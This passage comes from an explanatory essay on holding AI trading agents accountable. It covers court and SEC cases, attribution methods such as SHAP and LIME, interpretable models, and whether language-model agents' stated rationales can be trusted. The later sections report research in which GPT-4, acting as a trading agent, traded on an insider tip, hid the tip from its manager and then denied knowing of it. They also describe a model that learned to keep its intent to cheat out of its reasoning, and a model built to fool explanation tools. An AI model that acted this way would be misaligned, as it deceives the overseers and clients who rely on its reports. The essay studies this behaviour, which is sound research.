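VWM demanded that trading stop. Tyndaris sued for about $3 million in unpaid fees, and VWM counterclaimed for $23 million (Bloomberg, *‘Captain Magic’ Clashes With Tycoon Over $5 Billion Hedge Fund*), alleging that Tyndaris had misrepresented what K1 could do. The court would have had to decide how K1 worked, what Tyndaris had said about it, how the firm had tested it, whether the firm had the expertise to run it, and how much a prudent manager would have intervened.

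These issues call for different explanations. To prove misrepresentation, VWM had to compare the sales claims with the system and its tests, but perhaps did not need to know why K1 traded as it did on 14 February. It is harder to judge whether Tyndaris acted prudently that day without knowing what K1 was responding to and what the staff could see. Lawyers at Simmons & Simmons expected that some defendant would eventually argue that a machine's independent decision breaks the chain of causation, but doubted that the argument would persuade a court. The parties settled in May 2020, according to Collyer Bristow, so no judge ruled on any of these issues, and no public judgment contains an explanation of K1 from Tyndaris.

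The American case against Two Sigma, a large manager of computer-run funds, also ended in a settlement, but with a public account of what had gone wrong. In January 2025 the SEC (2025) charged two of the group's companies with breaching their fiduciary duty, the duty to act in their clients' interests, by failing to reasonably address known weaknesses in their investment models. Carlton Fields' *Builder of Investment Models Deviates From Blueprints* dates the problem to 2019, when, the SEC alleged, the firm knew that certain employees had too much access to its models. One employee later made unauthorised changes. Two Sigma took four years to address weaknesses that its own staff had noticed, according to Bloomberg Law's *Two Sigma Waited Four Years to Fix Known Flaw, SEC Alleges* (2025). The firm repaid $165 million to the affected funds and accounts and agreed to $90 million in penalties,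 without admitting or denying the allegations.

The delay needed an explanation, and only people at the firm could give one. The SEC didn't need to know why any model had bought any share.

None of the four disputes, then, depended on examining a model to see why it selected one investment over another. The forum wanted to know why people had chosen a fallback price, commissioned a program, made a claim to a client or left a weakness alone. Four cases support only a tentative conclusion, and two of them ended before trial. In the other two, the programs were simple enough for experts to agree on what the programs had done, which allowed the judges to concentrate on the people. With an opaque agent, the forum may have to establish whether the loss came from the model, the data or tampering before it knows whose conduct to examine.

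### Paying without explaining

Explaining an agent's trades might seem unnecessary if the firm had to pay for the agent's mistakes regardless of fault. The law already makes employers pay for many wrongs by their employees, however careful the employer was, and makes manufacturers pay for injuries from defective products. A similar rule for trading agents would compensate investors quickly and spare courts from having to interpret neural networks. It would also give firms a reason to take care, since they would bear the cost of every mistake, and they could investigate their agents privately in whatever way worked best.

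This proposal works well for some harms. If the investor had ruled out companies like Norvik, the mandate and the fill are enough to prove a breach, and the firm can refund the $30,000 without anyone knowing why the agent bought the shares. The proposal also works for orders that nobody authorised, such as those Knight Capital's software sent one morning in 2012.

Ordinary trading losses are different, because even a sound agent produces so many of them. The agent with a 52% hit rate, which gains or loses $30,000 on each trade, would typically gain $1.56 million and lose $1.44 million over 100 trades, for a profit of $120,000. A firm that had to refund every loss would pay its client $1.44 million, so it could offer the service only for a fee that took nearly all the gains. Liability therefore has to be limited to losses that someone wrongly caused. The size of a loss doesn't show whether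 it was wrongly caused, so somebody has to examine the grounds for the trade, or at least how the firm built and ran the agent.

People also want more from accountability than compensation. Two Sigma repaid its clients for their losses during the SEC's investigation, but the SEC still imposed penalties, which also covered a separate breach of the rules protecting whistleblowers. A forum that imposes a penalty is judging that the firm was at fault, and it can't do that fairly if it can't tell carelessness from bad luck.

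Compensation also deters poorly when victims don't notice the harm. One trading firm testified that it had lost $480 to Coscia in 400 milliseconds, and few firms would go to court over that amount. If a scheme makes $1.4 million at other traders' expense and they recover their money one time in ten, its operator can still expect to keep $1.26 million on average. Deterring such a scheme takes a punishment well beyond the harm proved, and most people would want to reserve that for someone who had done wrong.

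The remaining issue is correction, since a refund to the Norvik investor does not fix the news service's confusion over company names, which may mislead other funds too. The firm could find the fault itself and say nothing, but it might then be slow to fix it. Two Sigma's employees noticed the weaknesses in its models years before the firm acted. An outside forum that can demand an explanation puts pressure on a firm to act on what it already knows.

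### A person who approves each trade

Firms often try to secure accountability by having a person approve what the machine proposes, known as keeping a human in the loop. This records who signed off on each trade, but in 2026 some officials began to doubt that it does much more. *Risk.net*'s *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* reports warnings from executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, that checking individual outputs is inadequate for managing the risks of generative AI. They said firms should instead make someone responsible for the integrity of the whole process, as they would have done before they used AI.

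Some in the industry have reached a similar conclusion. *BoE told ‘human-in-the-loop’ model is breaking down as AI scales* (Jakubowski, 2026) reported in February that market participants had told the Bank of England the model was under strain as AI agents moved into core processes.

A reviewer who has to approve 2,000 orders in an eight-hour day has about 14 seconds for each, too little time to read even one news story about Norvik. The reviewer usually sees the agent's summary as well, and in the experiments on wrong advice, a fluent explanation made people more likely to accept a wrong answer. If the trade goes badly, the reviewer may take the blame for a decision they had very little control over. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

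Approval makes more sense for a fund that makes one large purchase a day. Its reviewer has time to read the favourable reports and might well notice that they are about a shipping company. A firm can measure whether reviewers do notice such things. Hardoon (2026), in *The 'human exception' in AI governance*, complains that algorithms are examined closely under AI rules while the humans beside them are taken on trust, and argues for holding both to the same standards. A firm could do this by slipping proposals with known faults into the queue and counting how many its reviewers reject. The manager responsible for the whole process would then have to answer for that figure and for how many trades each reviewer must check.

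## Explaining a trade by its inputs, and the choice of a simpler model

Step 4 of the argument is that an explanation given afterwards can show what a decision rested on. This step is most doubtful when a neural network or a learned policy chose the trade. The firm then usually has to apply a separate method to the model to explain the trade. A model small enough to check by hand is the easiest way to see what such methods can show.

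Suppose that Norvik's momentum signal M and news signal N are each either on (1) or off (0), and that the agent calculates

score = 2M + N + 3MN

and buys when the score is above 4. The last term is an interaction. It adds 3 points only when both signals are on, as if good news counted for more in a share that is already rising.

| Signals on | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | Don't buy |
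| News only | 1 | Don't buy |
| Momentum only | 2 | Don't buy |
| Both | 6 | Buy |

On Monday both signals were on, so the score was 6 and the agent bought.

### Dividing the score between the signals

Feature attribution divides a model's output among its inputs. This is difficult here because 3 of the 6 points come from the interaction between the two signals and belong to neither alone. SHAP, which the computer scientists Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, uses a method from game theory that Lloyd Shapley worked out in 1953 for sharing a group's earnings among its members. The members join one at a time, and each receives the amount they add to the total. That amount depends on the order in which they join, so Shapley averaged it over every possible order.

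SHAP treats the inputs as the members and the model's output as the earnings. Pei, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Market Regime Council for Dynamic Credit Assignment in Multi-Agent LLM Decision Systems*, give the formula. With n inputs, the credit of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum covers every set S of inputs that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. The term v(S) is the model's output when the inputs in S have their actual values and all the others have baseline values, which represent their absence. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly the members of S come before i.

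The baseline is a share with both signals off, which scores 0. Turning on momentum first raises the score from 0 to 2, and turning on news then raises it from 2 to 6. In the other order, news raises the score from 0 to 1, and momentum then raises it from 1 to 6. Averaged over the two orders, momentum's credit is 3.5 (the average of 2 and 5) and news's credit is 2.5 (the average of 4 and 1). The credits add up to 6, the gap between Norvik's score and the baseline.

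An investor might instead want to know why the agent bought Norvik rather than Selby, the rival whose price was also rising but which had no good news. The right baseline is then momentum on and news off, which scores 2. Momentum gets no credit because it is the same for both shares, and news gets all 4 points of the difference.

A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change to the inputs that would have reversed the decision. With momentum off, Norvik's score falls to 1, and with news off it falls to 2. Turning off either signal would have stopped the trade.

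| Method | Result | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP, from both signals off | Momentum 3.5, news 2.5 | Why was the score 6 rather than 0? |
| SHAP, from momentum only | Momentum 0, news 4 | Why did Norvik score higher than Selby? |
| Counterfactual | The purchase needed both signals | What would have stopped the purchase? |

All three results are correct, but a reader can easily mistake one for another. Someone told that momentum accounts for 58% of the score may wrongly conclude that the agent would have bought on momentum alone. If the good news was really about a shipping company, the counterfactual shows that the mix-up caused the purchase, whereas a 42% share for news leaves this unclear.

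Counterfactuals can also mislead. A firm could report only that the agent would not have bought without momentum, which is true but draws attention away from the faulty news. If the agent had instead bought at any score above 0.5, either signal alone would have been enough. Someone who switched the signals off one at a time would find that neither was necessary, and might wrongly conclude that neither had mattered.

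LIME, another common method, fits a straight-line formula to the model's behaviour around a single decision. An analyst alters the inputs many times, runs the model on each altered case, gives more weight to the cases most like the original, and finds the formula that best matches the results. Norvik has only four possible cases. If all four count equally, LIME gives momentum a slope of 3.5 and news a slope of 2.5. If the case with both signals off, the one least like Monday, gets almost no weight, the slopes rise to 5 and 4. The analyst has to decide how quickly the weights fall as cases become less like the original, and Monday's data don't determine the right setting.

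In *The AI explainability barrier is lowering*, a Risk.net report, the finance academic Daniele Bianchi says that open-source software can now apply these methods almost off the shelf and can shorten the time a firm takes to approve a model for live trading. An exact Shapley calculation needs the model's output for every combination of inputs. There are 4 combinations for Norvik but more than a million for a model with 20 inputs, so programs calculate only a sample of them. Bianchi says most analyses now take minutes.

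### Explaining a learned policy

SHAP and LIME can also explain the actions of a reinforcement-learning agent, but whoever uses them must specify what they want to explain. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) distinguishes between explaining an agent's behaviour, the outcomes of that behaviour, and predictions of those outcomes. In its example, an agent follows the directions on signs and ignores the distances printed on them. The distances do not explain the agent's turns, but they help an observer predict how well it will do. Similarly, Norvik's volatility might help someone predict the fund's losses without having influenced the purchase. A chart of the inputs that best predict a fund's profits therefore does not explain its trades.

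A surrogate policy is a simple model that a developer trains to imitate a complicated one. The developer records what the agent did in many situations and fits a short decision tree or a linear formula to those records. For the Norvik model, the rule "buy when both signals are on" is a perfect surrogate. But suppose the news signal is on in 19 of every 20 cases in which the momentum signal is on. The rule "buy when momentum is on" would then match the agent's decisions at least 95% of the time, even though it leaves out the news signal, which was wrong on Monday.

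Trading researchers have had mixed results with surrogates. *So, Tell Me About Your Policy* (2025) describes an agent that could buy one unit of an asset, sell one unit short or do nothing at each step. A linear policy distilled from it kept most of the information and still made a profit, although the simulation had no trading costs. Portelli tried a harder case, with four agents that each traded the 30 shares in the Dow Jones index. Decision trees matched 49% to 58% of the agents' actions between July 2020 and June 2021. Always guessing an agent's most common action would have matched 34% to 45%, so the trees had learned something about the agents' behaviour, but they were wrong on at least four days in ten. Each action was also an average over all 30 shares, labelled as buy, hold or sell, so even a perfect tree could not have explained why an agent bought a particular company's shares.

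Reward decomposition addresses what an agent was trying to achieve. The developer splits the reward into parts, such as profit, trading costs and a penalty for risk, and the agent learns to estimate the future total of each part for every action it could take. Suppose the estimates for Norvik are a profit of $6,500, costs of $1,000 and a risk penalty of $2,500, for a total of $3,000. For Selby they are $5,000, $1,000 and $1,500, for a total of $2,500. The agent chose Norvik because $1,500 of extra profit outweighed $1,000 of extra risk penalty. An investor could object to that trade-off without knowing anything about neural networks. But the estimates don't show which data led the agent to expect a profit of $6,500, or whether that expectation was justified.

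Portelli uses the same name for a different calculation, which relates an agent's average return over 60 days to the inputs that attribution methods ranked as important in that period. This can show which indicators were prominent when the agent made money, but the evidence even for that is weak, because a test year of about 250 trading days contains only four non-overlapping 60-day periods.

Pei and colleagues apply Shapley's formula to whole agents. In their system, three language-model agents study prices, activity on cryptocurrency networks, and economic news and sentiment. Each agent proposes a portfolio, as do each pair and the full group. The program compares the past performance of these seven portfolios to calculate each agent's credit, and gives agents with more credit more influence over the next trade. In a test on 13 cryptocurrencies from March 2023 to December 2025, the system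 had a Sharpe ratio of 1.51, compared with 1.23 for holding bitcoin, before trading costs. The credits explain why the system gave one agent's proposal more weight than another's, but not why the agents made those proposals.

### Where the methods fail

Attribution becomes less reliable when inputs are correlated, as momentum and news usually are, since good news raises prices. In an extreme case, the two signals have always been on or off together. The formula 6M, which leaves out news, then fits the past exactly as well as 2M + N + 3MN. Yet from a baseline of both signals off, SHAP gives momentum 6 points under the first formula and 3.5 under the second. The entire difference comes from how the formulas score one signal without the other, a case that never occurs in the data.

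One version of SHAP avoids impossible cases by inferring missing inputs from the known ones. In this example, it would give news half the credit under the formula 6M, because good news implies that momentum is on. An auditor might then blame a news feed that the model never used. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports benefits from Causal SHAP, a variant that also accounts for how inputs depend on each other. But someone has to specify which inputs influence which, and in markets news and prices influence each other.

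Explanations can also be unstable. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite work by David Alvarez-Melis and Tommi Jaakkola showing that a small change in the data can drastically change the explanation, especially for methods such as LIME that work by altering inputs. But a stable method can still be inaccurate, since one that returned the same chart for every trade would be perfectly stable. In Portelli's tests, saliency, which measures how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in each input, was the most stable method but not the best at identifying the inputs that mattered.

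Different methods can also rank the same inputs differently. Portelli compared rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two methods rank inputs in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. Among the inputs that both methods placed in their top 20, τ ranged from 0.09 to 0.82, depending on the agent and the pair of methods. The lowest figure was for SHAP and the closely related GradientSHAP. Across all inputs, these two methods and a third agreed closely, with correlations of 0.92 to 0.98. They disagreed mainly about the order of the top inputs, which are the ones a reviewer reads.

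Anyone can check the Norvik results against the formula, but when two methods disagree about a neural network used for real trading, researchers have to use indirect tests. Portelli hid the inputs that SHAP had ranked highest and measured how well a simple stand-in model could still predict an agent's actions. If the ranking is right, this should reduce accuracy more than hiding inputs at random. For one agent it clearly did, with accuracy averaging 43%, compared with 50% when random inputs were hidden. For another, the difference was less than one percentage point. For the other two, hiding the top-ranked inputs reduced accuracy less than hiding random ones. The test is weak, because the stand-in predicted only 44% to 54% of actions correctly with nothing hidden.

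The lack of a right answer makes explanations easier to manipulate. In 2020 Dylan Slack and colleagues built a deliberately racist model for predicting which defendants would reoffend. The model detected the artificial cases that LIME and SHAP generate and applied a harmless rule to them. The explanations then pointed to the harmless rule, although the model judged every real defendant by race. A trading firm could hide a forbidden input in the same way, but it could also mislead without hiding anything from the explanation method. If it wanted to blame its news supplier for the Norvik loss, it could choose the baseline that gives news all the credit, and every number in its report would be correct. After a large loss, the party giving the explanation and the party receiving it usually have opposing interests. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite Sebastian Bordt and colleagues, who concluded in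 2022 that this ambiguity makes post-hoc explanations unsuitable when interests are opposed.

### Changing markets and earlier positions

Analysts often use the average of many cases as the baseline instead of a single share. In trading, that average changes with the market. In a calm month, each signal might be on for half of all shares, independently of the other. The average score is then 2.25, and SHAP divides the remaining 3.75 of Norvik's 6 points into 2.125 for momentum and 1.625 for news. In a strongly rising market, momentum might be on for 90% of shares. The average score is then 3.65, and momentum gets only 0.425 while news gets 1.925. Norvik, the model and the decision are the same in both cases. If the firm explains Monday's purchase months later, using recent shares as the baseline, it may name a different main cause than it would have on Monday evening.

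The agent's behaviour changes with the market too. One of Portelli's agents responded most strongly to how far the prices of Boeing, Salesforce and IBM were from their recent range in rising markets, and to the strength of price trends at JPMorgan and Goldman Sachs in sideways markets. A chart of its most important inputs over the whole year could therefore poorly describe what it was doing on any given day. The surrogate tree for another agent matched 68% of its actions in rising markets but only 52% in sideways ones.

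Trading decisions also depend on earlier decisions. Suppose the agent could buy Norvik on Monday only because it had sold another holding the previous Friday and had $500,000 in cash. An attribution method would correctly attribute the purchase partly to the cash, but the cash came from Friday's sale, which may have depended on a trade the week before. Counterfactuals have the same limitation. Switching off Monday's news signal leaves Monday's holdings unchanged, but a whole week without good news might have left the agent with different shares and less cash. To explain this, the firm would have to rerun the agent from an earlier date under altered conditions, and no record can show whether or how its simulated orders would have moved prices.

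Pei and colleagues found a similar problem in the credits themselves. If every past return counts equally, an agent that was lucky in the first weeks can keep undue influence for a long time. Their system therefore gives older returns less weight, so a return from 252 periods earlier counts about 37% as much as the latest one.

Step 4 therefore holds only in a limited form for these models. If the firm still has the model and Monday's inputs, it can test exactly whether the agent would have bought without the good news. The result is a true and useful explanation that doesn't depend on a choice of baseline. Percentages meant to show how much each input mattered are much less reliable, and a summary of the agent's general strategy may not fit this trade.

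### Rudin's case for interpretable models

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that people should stop explaining opaque models for high-stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead. Her central argument is that an explanation completely faithful to the model would be equivalent to it, so the firm could use the explanation in the model's place. Any other explanation is sometimes wrong. If a surrogate is right 90% of the time, someone who asks about one trade can't tell whether the answer is among the 10% that are wrong.

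This objection is strong against surrogates but weaker against counterfactuals. The statement "The agent would not have bought Norvik without the good news" can be exactly true of Monday's trade even though it leaves out nearly everything else about the model.

Rudin also denies that interpretable models must be less accurate. When the inputs are meaningful quantities such as age or income, many models often predict about equally well, and at least one of them is likely to be simple. In Rudin's best-known example, a few rules about age, sex and previous offences predict arrests about as accurately as COMPAS, a secret commercial formula that American courts have used to estimate whether defendants will be arrested again.

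The Norvik model shows how this can happen. The closest formula without an interaction is 3.5M + 2.5N − 0.75. It is a generalised additive model, in which each input contributes separately, so a person can read the effect of each one directly. The formula gives a score of 5.25 instead of 6 when both signals are on, and at most 2.75 otherwise. Its scores are less accurate, but it leads to the same decision in all four cases. If the agent also used the score to set the size of its purchase, it would have bought about an eighth less with this formula.

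Bianchi also calls the choice between simplicity and effectiveness "a false dilemma", but for the opposite reason. He thinks post-hoc tools let firms understand complex models well enough to use them. Given the evidence on those tools, this is too optimistic when a firm has to explain a single disputed trade, though the tools may still help a developer spot a faulty input before a model goes live.

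Rudin's claim about accuracy may not carry over to trading. Traders compete away any pattern they discover, whereas defendants don't change their behaviour because a court has discovered that age predicts arrest. Simple patterns are the easiest to find, so the remaining profits may lie in patterns too complicated for a readable model to capture.

### What a simpler model costs in returns

The best-known evidence that simpler models earn much less comes from Shihao Gu, Bryan Kelly and Dacheng Xiu, who in a 2020 paper compared ways of predicting the monthly returns of nearly 30,000 American shares over 60 years. A regression on three familiar characteristics explained 0.16% of the variation in returns on new data, while the best neural network explained 0.40%. Both figures are tiny, but small advantages add up over thousands of shares. A strategy that bought the shares with the highest neural-network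 forecasts and sold short those with the lowest had a Sharpe ratio of 1.35, more than double that of a leading regression strategy. At a volatility of 10%, that means a return of 13.5% a year above the risk-free rate instead of less than 6.8%.

These returns don't include trading costs. Doron Avramov, Si Cheng and Lior Metzker later found that much of the profit from such methods came from shares that are difficult or expensive to trade. In the original study, the neural networks performed best with three hidden layers and worse with more.

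Kelly, Malamud and Zhou (2024), in *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction*, argued that simple models severely understate how predictable the stock market is, and that models should have more parameters than observations. In their most striking example, they turned 15 economic and market variables into 12,000 random combinations and used them to predict the American market's return for the next month, after training on only the previous 12 months. An earlier version (Kelly and colleagues, 2022) credited much of the gain to the model's ability to predict recessions. *The Virtue of Complexity Everywhere* (2022), by the same economists, extended the claim to every asset class they tested. If they are right, a firm that insists on a readable model gives up a lot of money.

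Nagel (2025), in *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction*, worked out what the model with 12,000 inputs was doing. With so many inputs and so few months, its forecast is just a weighted average of the 12 returns it was trained on. A month gets more weight if the 15 variables then had values similar to today's. The similarity of two months is

exp(−2d²)

where d is the distance between their variables. It is 0.61 at a distance of 0.5 but only 0.14 at a distance of 1. Most of the variables change slowly, so the most similar months are usually the most recent ones. The model therefore buys more after the market has risen and less when the variables have been changing rapidly. This is a simple momentum strategy with an adjustment for volatility, and it happened to work well in the past.

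To check whether the model had learned that momentum was profitable, Nagel altered the historical returns so that rises tended to be followed by falls. A model that learned from its data would have reversed its bets, but this one kept betting on momentum and did badly. When Nagel instead removed most of the predictive information from the 15 variables but kept their slow movement, the model did almost as well as before.

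Nagel's result also shows a weakness in feature attribution. SHAP would have divided each forecast among the 15 variables, such as inflation and the dividend yield, making the forecast look like a judgment about the economy. The forecast actually averages 12 past returns, but only the latest was an input, so SHAP could not have shown the other 11.

*(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction* (Guo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares the model with an even simpler rule, which forecasts next month's return as the average of the past 12 monthly returns. The table shows Sharpe ratios for investors who sized their positions by each forecast and for those who held the market.

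| Period | 12,000-input model | Average of past 12 months | Holding the market |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1931–1974 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| 1975–2020 | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.56 |
| 1931–2020 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.51 |

The complex model did about as well as the simple average in both periods. Since 1975, both have done much worse than holding the market. Guo and colleagues also replaced the model's inputs with inputs from randomly chosen other dates, which should have made them useless. About two thirds of these scrambled versions had a higher Sharpe ratio than the original model.

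Kelly and Malamud (2025) reply in *Understanding The Virtue of Complexity* that the challenges have "little bearing" on their theory or findings. They distinguish a model's nominal complexity, which is its number of parameters, from its effective complexity, which can be much lower. They also defend combining many models. Daniel Buncic found that the advantage of complexity disappears when one averages the forecasts of many random versions before measuring performance. According to Nagel, Kelly and Malamud answer that an average of many simple models is itself a complex model. Kelly works for AQR, a large manager of quantitative funds, and so has a commercial interest in the question. Their reply was last revised in November 2025, nine months before the comparison by Guo and colleagues.

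The critics have the better case on the 12-month example, because they can reproduce the model's results with a one-line rule. The theory might still hold where there are more data and stronger signals. The example also doesn't undermine the findings of Gu, Kelly and Xiu, who predicted differences between thousands of shares and so had far more observations than anyone has for the market as a whole.

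How much complexity helps may also depend on how fast the market is changing. A complex model needs a long history of training data, but a long history includes conditions that no longer apply. *The Nonstationarity-Complexity Tradeoff in Return Prediction* (Capponi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested a procedure that repeatedly chooses both the model and the length of history, using the returns of 17 American industries from 1990 to 2016. The procedure raised the monthly Sharpe ratio from 0.30 for the best method with a fixed history to 0.33. The advantage was clearest in the recession of 1990, when the methods with medium and long histories predicted worse than a constant forecast of zero. In such periods a simple model trained on recent data can beat a complex one trained on the full history, so a firm may lose nothing by using the readable model when its investors are most likely to demand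 explanations. But a firm that switches between models has to know which one was in use on the day of the trade.

How much performance a fund gives up by using an interpretable model therefore depends on the task. There is little sign that a simple model does worse at timing the whole market. It probably does worse at choosing among thousands of shares, as the Norvik agent does, though by less after trading costs than the published Sharpe ratios suggest. A fund could estimate the difference for itself by running an interpretable model alongside the opaque one and comparing their results after costs. Measuring a small difference would take years, but the fund would see immediately which trades the interpretable model would have refused.

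### How trading firms handle complexity

People who build trading models have their own reasons to keep them simple. Hansen interviewed developers and users of machine learning in trading and investment for *Handling Complex Financial Models* and found that they rely on Ockham's razor, the principle of not adding needless complications. They use it to make models more accurate and reduce the risk of errors. It also preserves some human judgment in work that is otherwise largely automated. For these practitioners, simplicity partly protects against models that fit chance patterns in old prices, so it can increase returns as well as reduce them.

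Other firms accept opaque models and try to make sense of them. In *Toward a Sociology of Machine Learning Explainability*, Borch and Min studied how one firm tried to explain the predictions of its deep neural networks. According to Tung's *Comprehending machine learning explainability*, it was a high-frequency trading firm that the researchers followed over time. They found that the staff partly described the system in human terms and partly adapted their own thinking to how the machine worked. The staff knew the system well and kept working to explain it, whereas an outside investor with a SHAP chart would have lacked that experience.

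Familiarity has limits too. *The Absorption and Multiplication of Uncertainty in Machine-learning-driven Finance*, another study of practitioners, describes "critical model uncertainty", in which firms adopt machine learning to reduce their uncertainty about markets but then can't explain how their models, particularly neural networks, reach their predictions. *Trading Beyond Understanding* (2026), a University of Copenhagen notice of Borch's new book, describes trading systems that are becoming opaque even to their designers.

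These studies rely on what practitioners said and did at work, and none shows whether firms with simpler models earned more. They do show that developers usually choose between a readable model and an opaque one over many decisions, each about whether to add another input or layer. Each time, they can still ask whether the improvement is worth the risk of being unable to explain a trade.

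## The reasons a language-model trading agent gives

A language-model agent seems to remove the need to choose between a readable model and an opaque one. Its neural network has billions of fitted numbers, yet the agent can state in plain English why it bought Norvik. If such rationales were reliable, step 4 of the argument would hold for some of the most opaque agents in use.

### How a rationale is produced

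A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It uses all the text so far to compute a score for every possible next token, and a program then picks one, usually by a weighted random draw. On Monday the text might contain Norvik's prices, the favourable reports, and an instruction to give a reason and then an order. The model writes the reason, "the price has risen for three weeks and the trend is strong", and the order, "buy 10,000 shares", by the same process, with no separate step that inspects the calculation and reports on it.

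A rationale written before the order can influence it, because the model computes the order from text that includes the rationale. But that text also includes the news reports, which can raise the score of "buy" whether or not the rationale mentions them. A rationale that mentions only momentum can therefore be true and still omit the news that led the model to choose "buy". It will still read well, because models learn from huge numbers of articles and analysts' reports that give acceptable reasons for buying shares, and can produce such reasons for almost any purchase.

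A rationale that comes after the order can't have influenced it. Shkolnikov (2026) demonstrated the problem in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* with a guessing game on two models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6. The prompt told the model to choose one of ten options secretly and reply only "DONE". At that point the text was identical in every run, so no run could contain a choice of its own. When Shkolnikov then asked which option the model had chosen, the answers were spread across all ten. When the text already contained a secret choice, the model assigned that choice a probability of about 99.9%.

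When a random draw settled the choice, the model explained whichever option had come up. When the text already contained the real reason, the model gave it. So if an investor asks the agent on Friday why it bought Norvik, and its log contains the purchase but no reason, the agent composes a new reason to fit the purchase. A reason that the firm stored before the order is better evidence, though it may be incomplete.

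The wording of a rationale can also vary while the decision stays the same. In *Shared Models, Selective Trading, and Order Flow* (2026), agents running on different language models repeatedly read the same announcement in a simulated market. Whenever they traded on it, the Mistral agents bought and the Qwen agents sold. One set of 41 Mistral purchases came with 41 differently worded reasons, while 17 of the Qwen sales shared one identically worded reason. The developer's choice between these two models fully predicted the direction of the trade, but nobody could have learned this from a single rationale.

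### Training on profit

Some developers train their agents further by reinforcement learning, with trading profit as the reward. The model writes a rationale and an order for many past dates, a program calculates how each order would have done, and training makes the model more likely to produce the texts that led to profitable orders. Ren and colleagues describe several trading systems that use reinforcement learning. Alpha-R1 uses portfolio returns as its reward when deciding which signals to activate, and Trading-R1 learns to write a structured investment thesis and turn it into a trade.

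Training changes the rationale and the order together, but only the order earns money. Suppose the model writes two texts about Norvik, one citing momentum and news and the other citing momentum alone, and both end with an order for 10,000 shares. If the price then rises by 1.3%, the order earns $6,500 in either case, so training does not favour the complete rationale. It could even favour a misleading one. If enthusiastic language tends to lead the model to place larger orders, and the market rose during the training period, the model can learn to write enthusiastically about shares whatever the evidence. Ren and colleagues conclude that such a model's reasoning text is not a record of how it reached its decision.

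Rewarding a model for its explanations doesn't easily solve this. According to Ren and colleagues, the model in a system called SEP learns from the best explanations it has written, but nobody checks whether these match what it decided. Penalising bad reasons can make the problem worse. In 2025 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model on programming tasks in which it could cheat, and penalised it when its reasoning mentioned cheating. The model learned to leave its intention to cheat out of its reasoning and often kept cheating. A fund that penalised its agent for mentioning inside information could get the same result.

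### An insider tip and a false report

The best-known experiment on a trading agent's false rationale dates from 2023. Jérémy Scheurer, Mikita Balesni and Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had GPT-4 play an agent called Alpha that managed a portfolio for an invented firm. Live Science's *ChatGPT will lie, cheat and use insider trading when under pressure* describes three pressures on the agent: its manager wrote that the company was doing badly and needed a much stronger quarter, its search for low-risk and medium-risk trades failed because the experimenters had set it up to fail, and a colleague predicted a downturn. The agent then received a tip about an unannounced merger, with a reminder that management disapproved of insider trading.

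The agent could ask for analysis, send messages or trade. If it traded, it had to tell its manager, Amy, what information it had used. *GPT-4 Wouldn’t Lie to Me . . . Would It?*, a DeepLearning.AI summary, gives the results of 300 runs and of several variations.

| Version of the scenario | Runs in which the agent traded on the tip | Of those, runs in which it hid the tip from Amy |
|---|---|---|
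| Original | About 75% | About 78% |
| Prompt discouraged illegal trades | About 8% | About 95% |
| No email about the firm's poor performance | 10% | 61% |
| No such email and no failed search for trades | 0% | None to count |

When the agent had hidden the tip, the experimenters asked whether it had known about the merger before trading, and it denied this about 88% of the time. In about half of all runs of the original version (0.75 × 0.78 × 0.88 ≈ 51%), GPT-4 traded on the tip, gave Amy another reason and, when asked, denied knowing about the merger beforehand. Discouraging illegal trades made them much rarer, but the agent reported the few that remained even less honestly. Under the strongest instruction, Ren and colleagues reported a rate of illegal trades that was nearly, but not exactly, zero.

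The model also wrote private reasoning before it acted, and in some runs this included the plan to mislead. One passage reads, "I must mention only the public market data in my message". The true rationale was in the log, but the report to Amy gave a false one, so a reviewer who read only the report would have approved the trade.

Shkolnikov objects that the experimenters supplied the role, the pressure and the opportunity. On this view, GPT-4 continued a story others had set up, and its behaviour doesn't show that it had formed its own aim to deceive. The experimenters also used a setting that allows less likely words to be picked at random, so some false reports may not have been the model's most likely answer. Both objections are good reasons not to call GPT-4 a schemer, but they matter less to a fund. People also give a real trading agent its role and put it under pressure to make money,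 and a false report misleads the fund's manager whatever its cause.

### The same scenario on newer models

Attempts to repeat the experiment have had mixed results. In *Chat Bankman-Fried*, a Bank of Italy study, Biancotti, Camassa and colleagues (2024) at first failed to reproduce the insider trade. They later got models to break basic rules of financial ethics, though OpenAI's o1-preview seemed to have stronger guardrails. The study did not test for deception.

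In late 2025 the Aithos Foundation ran the insider scenario on seven newer models, with 300 trials for each of 36 superficially different versions. According to its report, *Minor Wording Changes Produce Major Shifts in AI Behavior*, the GPT and Claude models refused to trade on the tip. The other four, from DeepSeek, Meta, Mistral and Alibaba, traded at rates that depended heavily on trivial details. Meta's Llama 3.3 traded on the tip in 43% of runs when its employer was called Meridian Partners and in 88% when it was called Phoenix Asset Management.

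The rate of violations also depends on how much randomness there is in the model's choice of words. *Low Temperature Evaluations* (Henselmans and Prinzhorn, 2025) found that raising this randomness from zero to a typical setting increased the rate for DeepSeek and Qwen from about 3–5% to 30–50%. These figures may overstate how often the models would commit violations in a new situation, because a follow-up, *Published Safety Prompts May Create Evaluation Blind Spots*, suggests that publishing a scenario can raise the rate in later tests.

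In the Aithos tests, the employer's name made a difference of 45 percentage points to how often Llama traded illegally. The tests did not count false reports, but the result also matters for rationales, because investors would not expect an explanation of a trade to mention the employer's name.

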